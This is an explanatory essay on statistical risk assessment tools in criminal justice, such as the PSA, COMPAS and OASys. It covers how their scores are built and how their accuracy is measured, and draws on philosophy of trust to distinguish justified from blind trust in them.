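# Justified and Blind Trust in Algorithmic Predictions in Criminal Justice

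## What are these predictions, and who uses them?

Risk assessment instruments are fixed procedures, usually statistical formulas, that use facts about a person to estimate how likely that person is to commit a new offence or miss a court date. Courts, probation services, prisons, parole boards and some police forces use them. Each person receives a score, which may be a number, a probability or a category such as low, medium or high. An official who has the score then decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail, how closely a probation officer supervises them, or when they leave prison.

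American courts have used some form of risk assessment since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's explainer *Risk Assessment*. For decades, this meant that a psychologist, social worker or probation officer formed an opinion. The instruments now in dispute replace most of that opinion with arithmetic (researchers call them actuarial, after insurers' tables). Nearly every US state had adopted one in some form by the time of the explainer, which appeared soon after the federal First Step Act of 2018 ordered a new instrument for prisons. Whether officials have good grounds for trusting the scores depends a good deal on what the scores are, and most are much simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests.

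### From old cases to a score

Developers start with a recorded outcome. Because nobody has a list of everyone who committed a crime, they use a new arrest, charge or conviction within a set period as a stand-in. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial American tool, count rearrest within two years. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, so a formula fitted to arrests partly measures where the police are busy. Missed court dates are similarly weak evidence of flight. As The Appeal points out, most people who miss one have forgotten it, or have no childcare or no home.

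Next, the developers need a large set of past cases with known outcomes. They look for facts that correlate with the outcome, weight each fact by how strongly it correlates, and add up the weights.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) illustrates the whole process because its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, created it in 2013 for a single decision, whether to let an accused person stay free until trial (pretrial release). *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes a dataset of 1,515,051 cases from seven states, the District of Columbia and the federal courts. The researchers could use only about half of them, the 746,525 in which the defendant spent some time free before trial. In the others, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial readiness*, the person had stayed in jail or the records had gaps. Someone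 held in jail until trial can't miss court or be arrested again on the street, so the restriction makes sense, but it means the formula is based only on people the system had released.

The researchers kept nine of the 960 candidate factors in the files. When one of the nine was present, the rates of missed court dates and new arrests were at least 5 percent higher, and the rate of arrests for violent crimes was nearly twice as high. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools in court, reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression. This standard method estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an outcome when the other factors are held constant. The developers then seem to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

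The finished formula fits on a page. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool, lists the following points in its *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Factor | Points: missed court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
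| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour (lesser offence) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony (serious offence) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
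| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| **Maximum** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

(The table has eleven rows because two of the nine factors come in a second version.)

For example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, has never served a jail or prison sentence, and missed a hearing last year. He gets 4 points on the scale for missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing). He gets 7 on the scale for a new arrest (2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing). He gets 2 on the scale for a violent arrest, which is reported only as a yes-or-no "violence flag". The flag requires at least 4 points, so he doesn't receive one.

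The points for missed court and for new arrest then convert to separate scores from 1 to 6. He scores 4 for missed court and 5 for new arrest. If the same arrest had come after he turned 23, he would have 5 points for new arrest instead of 7, and a score of 4.

The conversion table does not give the probability that corresponds to a score of 5, or to any other score. Those probabilities have to come from a validation study, which compares people's scores with what they went on to do. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) makes this comparison for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. The percentages below are from that study, converted from success rates to failure rates.

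| Score | Court points | Missed court | Arrest points | New arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 16.8% | 1–2 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 27.2% | 3–4 | 20.3% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 36.7% | 5–6 | 28.1% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 50.0% | 7–8 | 34.0% |
| 6 | 7 | 51.5% | 9–13 | 40.4% |

A high risk score can sound more alarming than the risk it represents. In New Mexico, two thirds of the people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest had no new arrest or charge before their cases closed, and neither did almost 60% of those who scored 6. The federal courts' pretrial tool has five levels. According to The Appeal, fewer than 20% of people at level 5 are later charged with a new offence, though a reader might guess that the level means a risk of 80% or more.

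About 39% of the New Mexico defendants were under some form of pretrial supervision, so the percentages in the table show what people did under the conditions that courts had set, which may differ from what they would have done without them. The rates also differ between places. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, found that in Multnomah County, Oregon, 43.2% of people with the highest PSA court score missed court, compared with 51.5% in New Mexico. Among people with the lowest score, the Oregon rate was higher, at 14.5% compared with 10.0%. These differences may be partly because the Oregon study counted only absences that led to a warrant and included lesser offences.

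Lovins and Magnuson also warn that the tool does not give an individual's actual probability. The 34% applies to the group of people whose totals fall in the same band as the 22-year-old's. He may differ from most of them in a way the nine factors leave out, and a judge who meets him may or may not notice.

### From arrest to parole

The police supply much of the data, because their arrests lead to the pending charges and convictions counted in the next assessment. Under the PSA, staff calculate the score only after arrest. Some police also use scores, however. In England and Wales, they use the same predictor of sexual reoffending as the prison and probation service, according to the Ministry of Justice's reply to an information request, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025).

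In Multnomah County, the next person to deal with the 22-year-old would be a recognizance officer, a county employee who works inside the jail. The officer fills in the PSA from existing databases without talking to him. The county's previous tool required a three-question interview, which took so much staff time that many people came to court without a score. Now everyone booked into the jail gets one.

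The judge receives the result in a short report at a hearing, which in most American courts takes place within a day or two of booking. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, *Public Safety Assessment*, lists the arguments of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer among the things a judge considers alongside the score. If they have the report, the prosecutor can cite a high score to argue for strict conditions, and the defence lawyer can cite a low score to argue for lenient ones.

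Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* requires every jurisdiction to write a Release Conditions Matrix before it starts. This grid matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision, and it is based on local policy, not statistics. Multnomah County's levels range from no reporting, through a monthly phone call, to weekly calls with perhaps one visit a month. Judges there use the scores only to choose among these levels, never to decide whether to detain someone. The county also leaves the violence flag out of the judges' report because officials feared that it would misinform them. San Francisco added exceptions that raise the level of supervision for certain charges whatever the score. A judge who follows "the PSA's recommendation" is therefore mostly following a grid that local officials drew up, and two people with identical scores can leave court under different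 conditions because they live in different counties.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and about 150 additional counties and cities, a few of which started only in 2026.

If the man pleads guilty or a court convicts him, the PSA no longer applies, but he may be assessed with COMPAS, the Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Equivant, formerly called Northpointe, sells it. The developers first built COMPAS to help corrections departments manage their cases. Its use then spread to sentencing, where the judge can see the score in the court-ordered report on the defendant's background. The questionnaire is public, but *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who complain that the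 company will not share the weights.

A probation officer is more likely to use the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which dates from the 1990s. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as one of the most widely used instruments in the world for sentencing and probation. It grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, and its designers based the form of the calculation on theory and earlier research. Current user numbers are hard to find for both the LSI-R and COMPAS, so their share of the field is known only by reputation.

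If the man goes to prison, a parole board may see a score when it considers releasing him. Pennsylvania's board has had its own decision aid for this, which is more complicated than anything used earlier in his case.

In England and Wales, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation staff have used since 2001, covers most of the process after conviction. Prison Reform Trust's *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry*, the charity's evidence to Parliament, classes it as structured professional judgement: the form organises the assessor's thinking and includes several statistical scores. One of these, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, uses only age, gender and criminal history, according to Francis, Humphreys and colleagues (2009) in *OGRS 3*. Other parts of OASys use factors that can change, such as drug use, work and housing. For a prisoner whose sentence has no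 fixed end, the probation officer in charge of the case should review the OASys assessment 24 weeks before the person first becomes eligible for parole, according to Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and sentence planning*. Government statisticians also use the reconviction scale to adjust national reoffending rates for changes in the mix of offenders, as the Ministry of Justice's *Technical guide to proven reoffending* sets out.

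Staff completed 476,474 OASys assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, and the database then held 7.09 million, counting unfinished ones and repeat assessments of the same person. *UK*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, converted the annual figure to more than 1,300 people a day and called OASys a system that uses AI. The daily figure is correct for assessments, but some people will have had more than one in the year. The term "AI" overstates what OASys is, a questionnaire with some formulas in it. The ministry had planned to roll out a replacement nationally in 2026, but in August of that year it was still appointing a supplier to build parts of the new service, according to a contract notice on the procurement site D3 Tenders.

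The word is often used this loosely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most instruments now in use rely on old statistical methods rather than machine learning, in which a computer tries many versions of a formula and keeps the one with the smallest error. When researchers tried to reconstruct COMPAS in 2018, it looked much like a weighted sum. The review found only one working example of advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole tool. It is a "random forest", in which a computer builds many decision trees from the data and combines their predictions.

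There are decent reasons to use simple models here. Machine learning helps most with rich data such as images, sound and text, but these predictions use only a handful of facts, such as age, past convictions and employment. Studies comparing the two approaches on crime data give mixed results, and the more complicated models are harder to explain. Most arguments about trusting "the algorithm" in criminal justice are therefore about a short sum based on a criminal record, and the formula is sometimes secret.

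### How to read an accuracy figure

Claims about these tools usually cite a single number, but what that number measures varies. Suppose a county scores 1,000 people, and the tool rates 300 of them high-risk. Of those 300, 150 later reoffend. Another 150 reoffend among the other 700, for a total of 300 people who reoffend.

| | Reoffended | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 150 | 150 | 300 |
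| Not labelled high risk | 150 | 550 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of people the tool classified correctly, which here is 150 + 550 out of 1,000, or 70%. A county that had no tool and labelled nobody high risk would also be 70% accurate, because 700 of the 1,000 stay out of trouble. The rarer the outcome, the more accurate it is to never predict it. A rule of never predicting violence would therefore be highly accurate, yet it would identify none of the people who go on to commit violent offences.

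The tool's labels are still informative, since 50% of people in its high-risk group reoffend, compared with 21% of the rest. An official with only 300 supervision places would do better to use these labels than to choose people at random.

A false positive is a person whom the tool labels high risk and who does not reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of all people who did not reoffend that the tool labeled high risk, which here is 150 out of 700, or 21%. (The reoffending rate in the lower group is also 21%, but this is a coincidence of the example; the two groups of 700 are different people.) This rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a high-risk label is wrong, which is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Both figures are accurate, so a defender of the tool can truthfully cite the first and a critic the second.

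Both figures depend on the threshold, the point on the scale at which "high risk" begins. Suppose the county lowers it, so that 500 people get the label and 210 of them reoffend. The tool now misses only 90 reoffenders instead of 150, but it flags 290 people who would not have reoffended. The false positive rate rises to 41%, and accuracy falls to 62%. Whether this is worse depends on how one weighs an unnecessary detention against a preventable crime, which data cannot settle. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of threshold as a question of values.

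Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold mostly use the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The original example has 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. In 82,500 of them, the reoffender has the high-risk label and the other person does not. In 22,500, the labels are reversed. The remaining 105,000 are ties, which each count as half and so add 52,500. The total is 135,000 out of 210,000, an AUC of about 0.64. This is ordinary for the field, as Lovins and Magnuson put most criminal justice tools between 0.60 and 0.70. A tool with only two categories produces many ties, and a finer scale can achieve a higher AUC with the same information.

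The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It would still be 0.64 if the county's manual told judges that "high risk" meant an 80% chance of reoffending, although the true figure is 50%. Such a manual would lack calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. A good ranking may be enough for an official who hands out a fixed number of supervision places. But a judge deciding whether a defendant is dangerous enough to lock up needs the percentage itself to be right, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report how well calibrated a tool is.

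## What separates justified trust from blind trust?

A judge who reads that a defendant scored 5 out of 6 on the PSA can check the arithmetic, because the formula is public. She can't repeat the research that derived the points from 746,525 past cases, and she probably has no time to find out whether they suit her county. With COMPAS she can't check even the arithmetic, because the company keeps the weights secret. In both cases she has to trust what other people tell her, as she does with a DNA report or a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Judges could hardly work otherwise, so this dependence alone doesn't make her trust blind.

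### Relying on a tool and trusting it

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Relying on a score means letting it influence a decision, whatever one thinks of it. A judge who doubts the score but follows it because court policy requires it is relying on it. Philosophers disagree about what else trust involves.

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which set off much of the modern discussion, held that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on another person's goodwill and so leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal. Baier's example is Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he didn't keep his routine for their sake.

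Goodwill may be too much to expect in professional life. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen recalls the philosopher Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead of goodwill. In her example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague might come to count on the leftovers. If there are none one day, the colleague goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because nobody promised any.

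Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He lists five components of trust: confidence, a belief in the other's competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive such as goodwill or duty. AI can satisfy only the first three. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people who built it and use it. His example is eBay, whose users rely on the website and trust the company. On this view, a judge relies on the PSA, a formula that has no goodwill and makes no commitments, but she can trust only people and organisations: the researchers, the county officials who adopted it and the officer who filled it in.

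Nguyen thinks that people can trust objects too. In his sense, to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A novice climber relies on her rope but keeps testing it and telling herself that it will hold. An experienced climber trusts the rope, in that she has put it out of her mind and thinks about the climb. Trust of this kind is a disposition, so a strong enough reason can still interrupt it. Such trust can also coexist with general doubts. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how often memory fails and still never questions her recollection of breakfast. Likewise, a judge who attends a lecture on the flaws of risk assessment in the morning would still trust the scores if she accepted every one without question that afternoon.

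Nguyen's and Ryan's positions are closer than they look. Nguyen offers his account as one form of trust alongside the kind people have in each other, and *Keep Trusting*, an article on trustworthy AI, similarly treats trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the classical accounts hard to apply to AI and proposes a pragmatic one. Nguyen seems right about busy courtrooms, where a judge reads the score and accepts it without questioning it. Ryan is right that only people can answer for a bad score. A definition of trust that suits the courtroom should therefore cover both relying on a score and relying on the people responsible for it, without checking the score each time.

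Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something she values. Her examples are mostly of people who risk something of their own, such as a stamp collection or their bodily safety, whereas a judge who trusts a score risks the defendant's liberty and other people's safety. Someone whose own rope breaks becomes more careful about ropes, but if a bad score keeps a harmless man in jail, he suffers the harm and the judge may never find out. Experience therefore corrects misplaced trust less well here than in ordinary life, so the judge needs better grounds for trusting the score from the start.

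### What could justify it?

Hardwig (1985) defends taking things on authority in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to think that others have good reasons to believe it. Because a layperson knows less than the expert about the expert's subject, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A judge who thinks that three points for a pending charge is too many and privately subtracts one is probably making the forecast worse.

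Hardwig's argument helps the judge only if she has reasons to trust the people behind the score, and a number on a printed report doesn't give her any. She may also be relying on a long chain of people, trusting the court administrator, who trusts the developers, who trusted the clerks who typed in the arrests. If nobody has ever compared the scores with outcomes in this county, everyone in the chain wrongly believes that someone else has the evidence.

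In a 2001 article, Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments that rival experts give, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts (including their credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and the experts' past records.

A judge has some of each kind of evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. She may hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue over a score, but neither is likely to know much statistics, and the better speaker may have the worse case. Four states and about 150 other counties and cities use the PSA, but Goldman argues that agreement adds support only if people reached their views at least partly independently. If most of these places adopted the tool because their neighbours had, the later adoptions add little support. Self-interest is easier to assess, because a judge can ask whether the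 only favourable study came from the company that sells the tool.

A track record ought to be the best evidence of whether to trust a prediction method, since a novice can sometimes check it without understanding the method. Someone who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still look up at the predicted time. A risk score is harder to check. If the New Mexico rates apply, a score of 5 for new arrest means a 34% risk, which is consistent with any one defendant being arrested or not. If a defendant is jailed, nobody can observe what they would have done outside. Checking the score's record requires following hundreds of released people, so the judge has to depend on the researcher who does this.

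O'Neill moved the question from trust to trustworthiness. More trust is not always better. "Deceivers can attract others' trust", she writes in a passage that Ryan quotes, and people also mistrust those who deserve better. Training that makes judges more confident in risk scores is therefore an improvement only if the scores merit that confidence. O'Neill suggests looking for honesty, competence and reliability in the task at hand. A judge can look for all three in a vendor or a county office, for example by asking whether it publishes unfavourable results. Honesty does not apply to a formula, so the judge can assess only its competence and reliability, and these depend on the task. A formula that does well at choosing who gets a reminder call may do badly at identifying violent people.

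Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that reliability is what justifies trust in scientific computer simulations. These simulations involve far more steps than any human could inspect, but they argue that nobody needs to inspect them. In their view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true results most of the time. They borrow this idea, known as reliabilism, from Goldman, who compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a good machine means the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

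Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, and each has a counterpart in criminal justice. The first is verification and validation. Verification would check that the county's software adds up the points correctly, and validation would check the scores against later arrests. The second is robustness analysis, which would show whether differently built models agree. The third is the history of earlier uses, and the fourth is expert opinion, which they consider rather weak by itself.

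Whether using a risk score is a reliable process depends on which belief it is supposed to justify. In New Mexico, 40.4% of the people with the highest arrest score had a new arrest or charge. A judge who reads that score as "this man will be arrested again" holds a belief that is false more often than true, so the process is unreliable for her purpose. The same study may give good support to the belief that about 40% of people with this score are arrested again. These tools cannot reliably predict whether a particular person will be arrested again, and good calibration is the closest they can come.

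Good test results can also mislead. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial features. Its AUC was 0.954, far above the 0.60 to 0.70 that is usual for risk assessment. (Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of the labels were correct, but AUC measures ranking, so the share of correct labels may have differed.) When the researchers retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán nevertheless argues that facial features could not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

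Durán's conclusion is plausible, but it is not obvious how it follows from his theory. If an algorithm is reliable when its outputs are mostly true, the network seems to qualify, at least on its own photographs. Part of Durán's answer is that reliability means a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and he doubts that the network would do as well with a larger and more varied set. He also wants other signs of reliability, including sound scientific practice. The PSA is in a stronger position because past convictions have a much better documented connection with future arrests than faces do. Still, a judge shouldn't accept a developer's AUC as sufficient evidence of reliability.

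A judge issues the detention order after reading the formula's score. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the same theory to human–AI teams. It treats complementarity, where the team does better than either the person or the machine alone, as one sign that the team's outputs are reliable. A county with a good instrument could still produce bad decisions if its judges followed the scores at the wrong times.

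### Would anything have changed if the tool were bad?

These accounts disagree about a judge who trusts a reliable tool for a bad reason. Suppose she believes its scores because the report is well laid out. On the simplest version of reliabilism, her belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek partly avoid this result by requiring people to give reasons for the methods they use to establish reliability.

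*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) argues that trust is warranted only if the tool's trustworthiness causes it. In the paper's example, a user trusts a program because of its attractive interface. The user may turn out to be right, since well-funded projects often have both good interfaces and good models. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone. The paper accepts that a trustworthy model can receive unwarranted trust. It also proposes measuring how much people trust a tool, making the tool worse or better, and then measuring their trust again.

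Under this definition, an official's trust is justified if she would have relied on the tool differently had it been bad. Suppose someone replaced the tools in two counties with a program that assigns scores at random but produces reports that look the same. In the first county, analysts compare scores with outcomes every year, report the results to the judges and can withdraw the tool. They would notice the change, and the judges would stop using the scores. These judges have justified trust even if none of them has seen the formula. Whether the law should allow or require them to see it is a separate question. In the second county, officials bought the tool after a sales presentation and have never checked the results, so the random scores could influence decisions for years.

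Such a swap is unlikely, but instruments deteriorate. As police change whom they arrest and courts start sending text reminders, a formula based on older cases gradually stops fitting new ones. Only trust that responds to evidence will end soon enough, which is a good reason to prefer this test to plain reliabilism for tools that stay in use for a decade.

A judge with justified trust would abandon a bad tool, but she would also keep a good one after an ordinary failure. A judge might stop using risk scores after a man with the lowest score commits a terrible crime, but she would have done the same with a good tool. In New Mexico, 8% of people with the lowest arrest score had a new arrest or charge, and with enough defendants one of the crimes will eventually be terrible.

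Another difficulty is that cases take months to close, so even careful analysts learn of a problem late. Meanwhile, judges rely on older results, which seems reasonable if the latest results were good and somebody is collecting the next ones.

Few judges will study the tool themselves, so most of their trust will be trust in an evaluation, as Jacovi and Miller point out. They say that the data must be accurate, conditions must not have changed much since the evaluation, and the measure must match what people are trusting the tool to do. Each requirement can fail in criminal justice. Arrest records are an imperfect guide to offending, a study from another state may not apply, and a respectable AUC doesn't show that the tool's percentages are right.

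#### Good trust with bad outcomes

The example county from earlier shows why one outcome isn't enough to tell whether trust was justified. Its tool leaves 700 of 1,000 people without a high-risk label, and of those 700, 150 reoffend and 550 do not. Suppose a second county has the same tool and the same results but has never tested the tool. A judge in each county releases two people because they have no high-risk label.

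| | The person stays out of trouble | The person reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| **County tests the tool and would drop a bad one** | Justified trust, and the score was right | Justified trust, and the score was wrong: one of the 150 |
| **County has never tested the tool** | Blind trust, and the score was right | Blind trust, and the score was wrong: also one of the 150 |

The judge in the top right cell was justified in trusting the tool, although newspapers may say otherwise. For the judge in the bottom left, the good outcome was luck, as far as she could know. Someone who investigates only after a released person commits a crime sees only the right-hand column and misses the blind trust that turned out well.

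The judge's own experience is also a poor substitute for testing. If labels were random, 70% of the people without a high-risk label would still stay out of trouble, because 70% of the whole county does. With the real tool, 79% do. A judge who releases 100 such people and manages to learn what became of them should expect about 79 successes with the real tool and 70 with the random one. Chance commonly moves a count like this by four or five in either direction, so after a hundred cases she could still easily be wrong about which tool she has. Either one would give her the impression that low scores are usually right.

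### Trusting the score, the instrument and the institution

A judge may have good grounds for trusting an instrument but not the particular score in front of her. The 22-year-old from the earlier example had 7 points for new arrest, of which 3 came from a pending charge. If that charge belongs to another man with the same name, the correct total is 4. The score then falls from 5 to 3, and the corresponding rate of new arrests in New Mexico falls from 34% to about 20%. A validation study of thousands of cases wouldn't reveal this error, but the defendant's lawyer might find it by asking him about the charge.

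The instrument can also be at fault when staff enter every fact correctly, because its formula may no longer fit the county. Nguyen similarly argues that climbers who wonder whether an old rope is safe need to know what has happened to it since it was made, not what the manufacturer intended. For an instrument, this means asking where and when people last tested it, and for which decision. Evidence that COMPAS worked well for managing cases, its original purpose, would not show that it was suitable for sentencing.

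Most judges can answer neither question alone, so they depend on the institution that runs the tool. The language of trust fits this relationship best, because a county office can make commitments. If the office promises to audit the data every year and quietly stops, it has let the judges down in a way that a formula can't. Hawley doubted that trust in groups is different from reliance on them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that Hawley moved the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to speak of group trust, and uses commitments to defend the idea. Even if Hawley was right, there are still identifiable people in the office who made the promise.

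Officials can apply the working test to each of the three by considering whether the judge would act differently if this man's record were wrong, if the formula were out of date, or if the analysts had stopped checking. If a county runs excellent annual studies but gives defendants no way to correct their records, there is reason to trust its instrument but much less reason to trust any one score.

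### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other available information contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit computers, introduced the term in the 1990s. They distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

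At a bail hearing, a judge commits an error of commission if she follows a score inflated by a pending charge that the file shows was dropped. She makes an error of omission if she looks no further because the score is low, and so misses that the defendant has threatened a witness, which the nine factors do not cover.

Whether trust is blind depends on a person's grounds for it, whereas automation bias concerns how she weighs the machine's output against other information. A judge could have excellent evidence that the instrument works and still show automation bias by ignoring an obvious error in one file. She could also read every file carefully without having any evidence about the instrument.

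In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See described appropriate trust as trust that matches what the machine can do. People misuse a machine when they trust it too much, and they leave a useful one unused when they trust it too little. Lee and See added that a large change in the machine's quality should lead to a large change in trust, and that trust should be specific to the part of the machine that deserves it. For instance, a judge can learn little about the PSA's violence flag from evidence about its score for missed court appearances.

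Unwarranted distrust of this kind is often called algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The algorithm's mistakes put them off, but they forgave similar or worse mistakes in people.

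Distrust can also be warranted. Jacovi and Miller define it the same way as trust, so it is warranted if the tool's failings cause it. An override, a decision that departs from what the score indicates, may therefore reflect good information or mere dislike of formulas, and counting overrides alone doesn't show which. Researchers can measure how often judges follow the scores, but whether a high rate is good depends on how good the scores are.

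### Is a reliable forecast the right kind of reason?

The discussion so far concerns whether a judge is justified in believing an algorithm's prediction. Some critics would accept that she is, but still object to her detaining someone because of it.

Part of their case comes from an old puzzle about statistical evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the price of a ticket. The probability that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. The count of tickets seems to be the wrong kind of evidence against him, and it still seems wrong if the probability is raised to 90%.

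David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012. If a witness says she saw the man climb the fence, her testimony probably would have been different had he bought a ticket, while the count would have been practically the same. They call evidence like the witness's sensitive. They also think sensitivity matters practically, because if courts punished people on the basis of group statistics, obeying the law would do little to protect an individual, so he would have less reason to obey it.

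A risk score is insensitive in this way. The 22-year-old scores 5 whether he is about to commit a burglary or has resolved to stay home. Testing the instrument every year makes the judges' trust depend on its quality, but the score still doesn't depend on what this man is going to do.

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that supposedly individual judgments also rest on generalisations. A judge who meets the defendant and finds him evasive is drawing on her untested beliefs about evasive people. If the law requires her to predict his behaviour and she discards the score, she has to rely on worse, unwritten generalisations.

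The reply is convincing against anyone who wants to keep prediction but exclude formulas, but it doesn't show that all predictive evidence is alike. A defendant who intended to appear in court probably wouldn't have bought a one-way ticket to another country, so the ticket is more sensitive to his plans than his age is. A judge could reasonably use the score as a starting point and give such evidence special weight, as long as she has some reason to think her adjustments improve the forecast.

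Other critics object that punishment should depend on what a person has done. Andrew von Hirsch, a leading defender of sentencing by desert, opposed longer sentences for people expected to reoffend. The PSA is not a sentencing tool, but its factors show the conflict. Being 22 or younger adds two points to the score for new arrest, and nobody deserves to lose his liberty for being 22. At sentencing, many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, since young people are often less able to control themselves, so a judge who used a similar score there could be counting youth both for and against the defendant. A pending charge adds three points, more than any other item on that scale, although no court has convicted the defendant of that charge.

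The usual legal defense of pretrial detention is that it isn't punishment. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allows judges to hold dangerous defendants until trial, reasoning that its purpose is to protect the public. Quarantine similarly confines people who have done nothing wrong. But if detention resembles quarantine, the state arguably owes detained people decent conditions and perhaps compensation, and jails rarely offer either. Someone can also lose his job after a week in a cell, whether or not his detention counts as punishment.

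The American criminologist Norval Morris proposed a compromise for sentencing in which desert sets the highest and lowest sentence an offence can justify, and the judge considers risk only within that range. Some reformers would go further and use scores only to shorten sentences or keep people out of prison. This prevents anyone from receiving a longer sentence than they deserve, although two people who deserve the same sentence can still get different ones because one is younger.

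How much these objections matter depends on what the judge does with the score. In Multnomah County, where judges use the PSA only to choose a level of supervision, a wrong forecast may mean a weekly phone call for the defendant. In New Mexico, about 60 of every 100 released defendants with the highest arrest score had no new arrest or charge before their cases closed. If judges had jailed everyone with that score, they would have jailed those people too. A judge could be fully justified in trusting that the other 40% had a new arrest or charge, and still have to decide whether that rate is high enough to hold someone.

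## What evidence is there that the scores deserve reliance?

Most of the evidence about risk scores comes from validation studies, which generally find that the common instruments predict better than chance. These studies don't test whether a judge without the score would have predicted just as well, which a court also needs to know.

### How well do the instruments predict?

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research on six American pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

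*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools, covering 597,665 people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs across all the studies ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. This narrower range deserves more weight because small samples produce extreme results by chance. Tools also tended to look better when their developers had co-written the study, and chance is a less likely explanation for that pattern.

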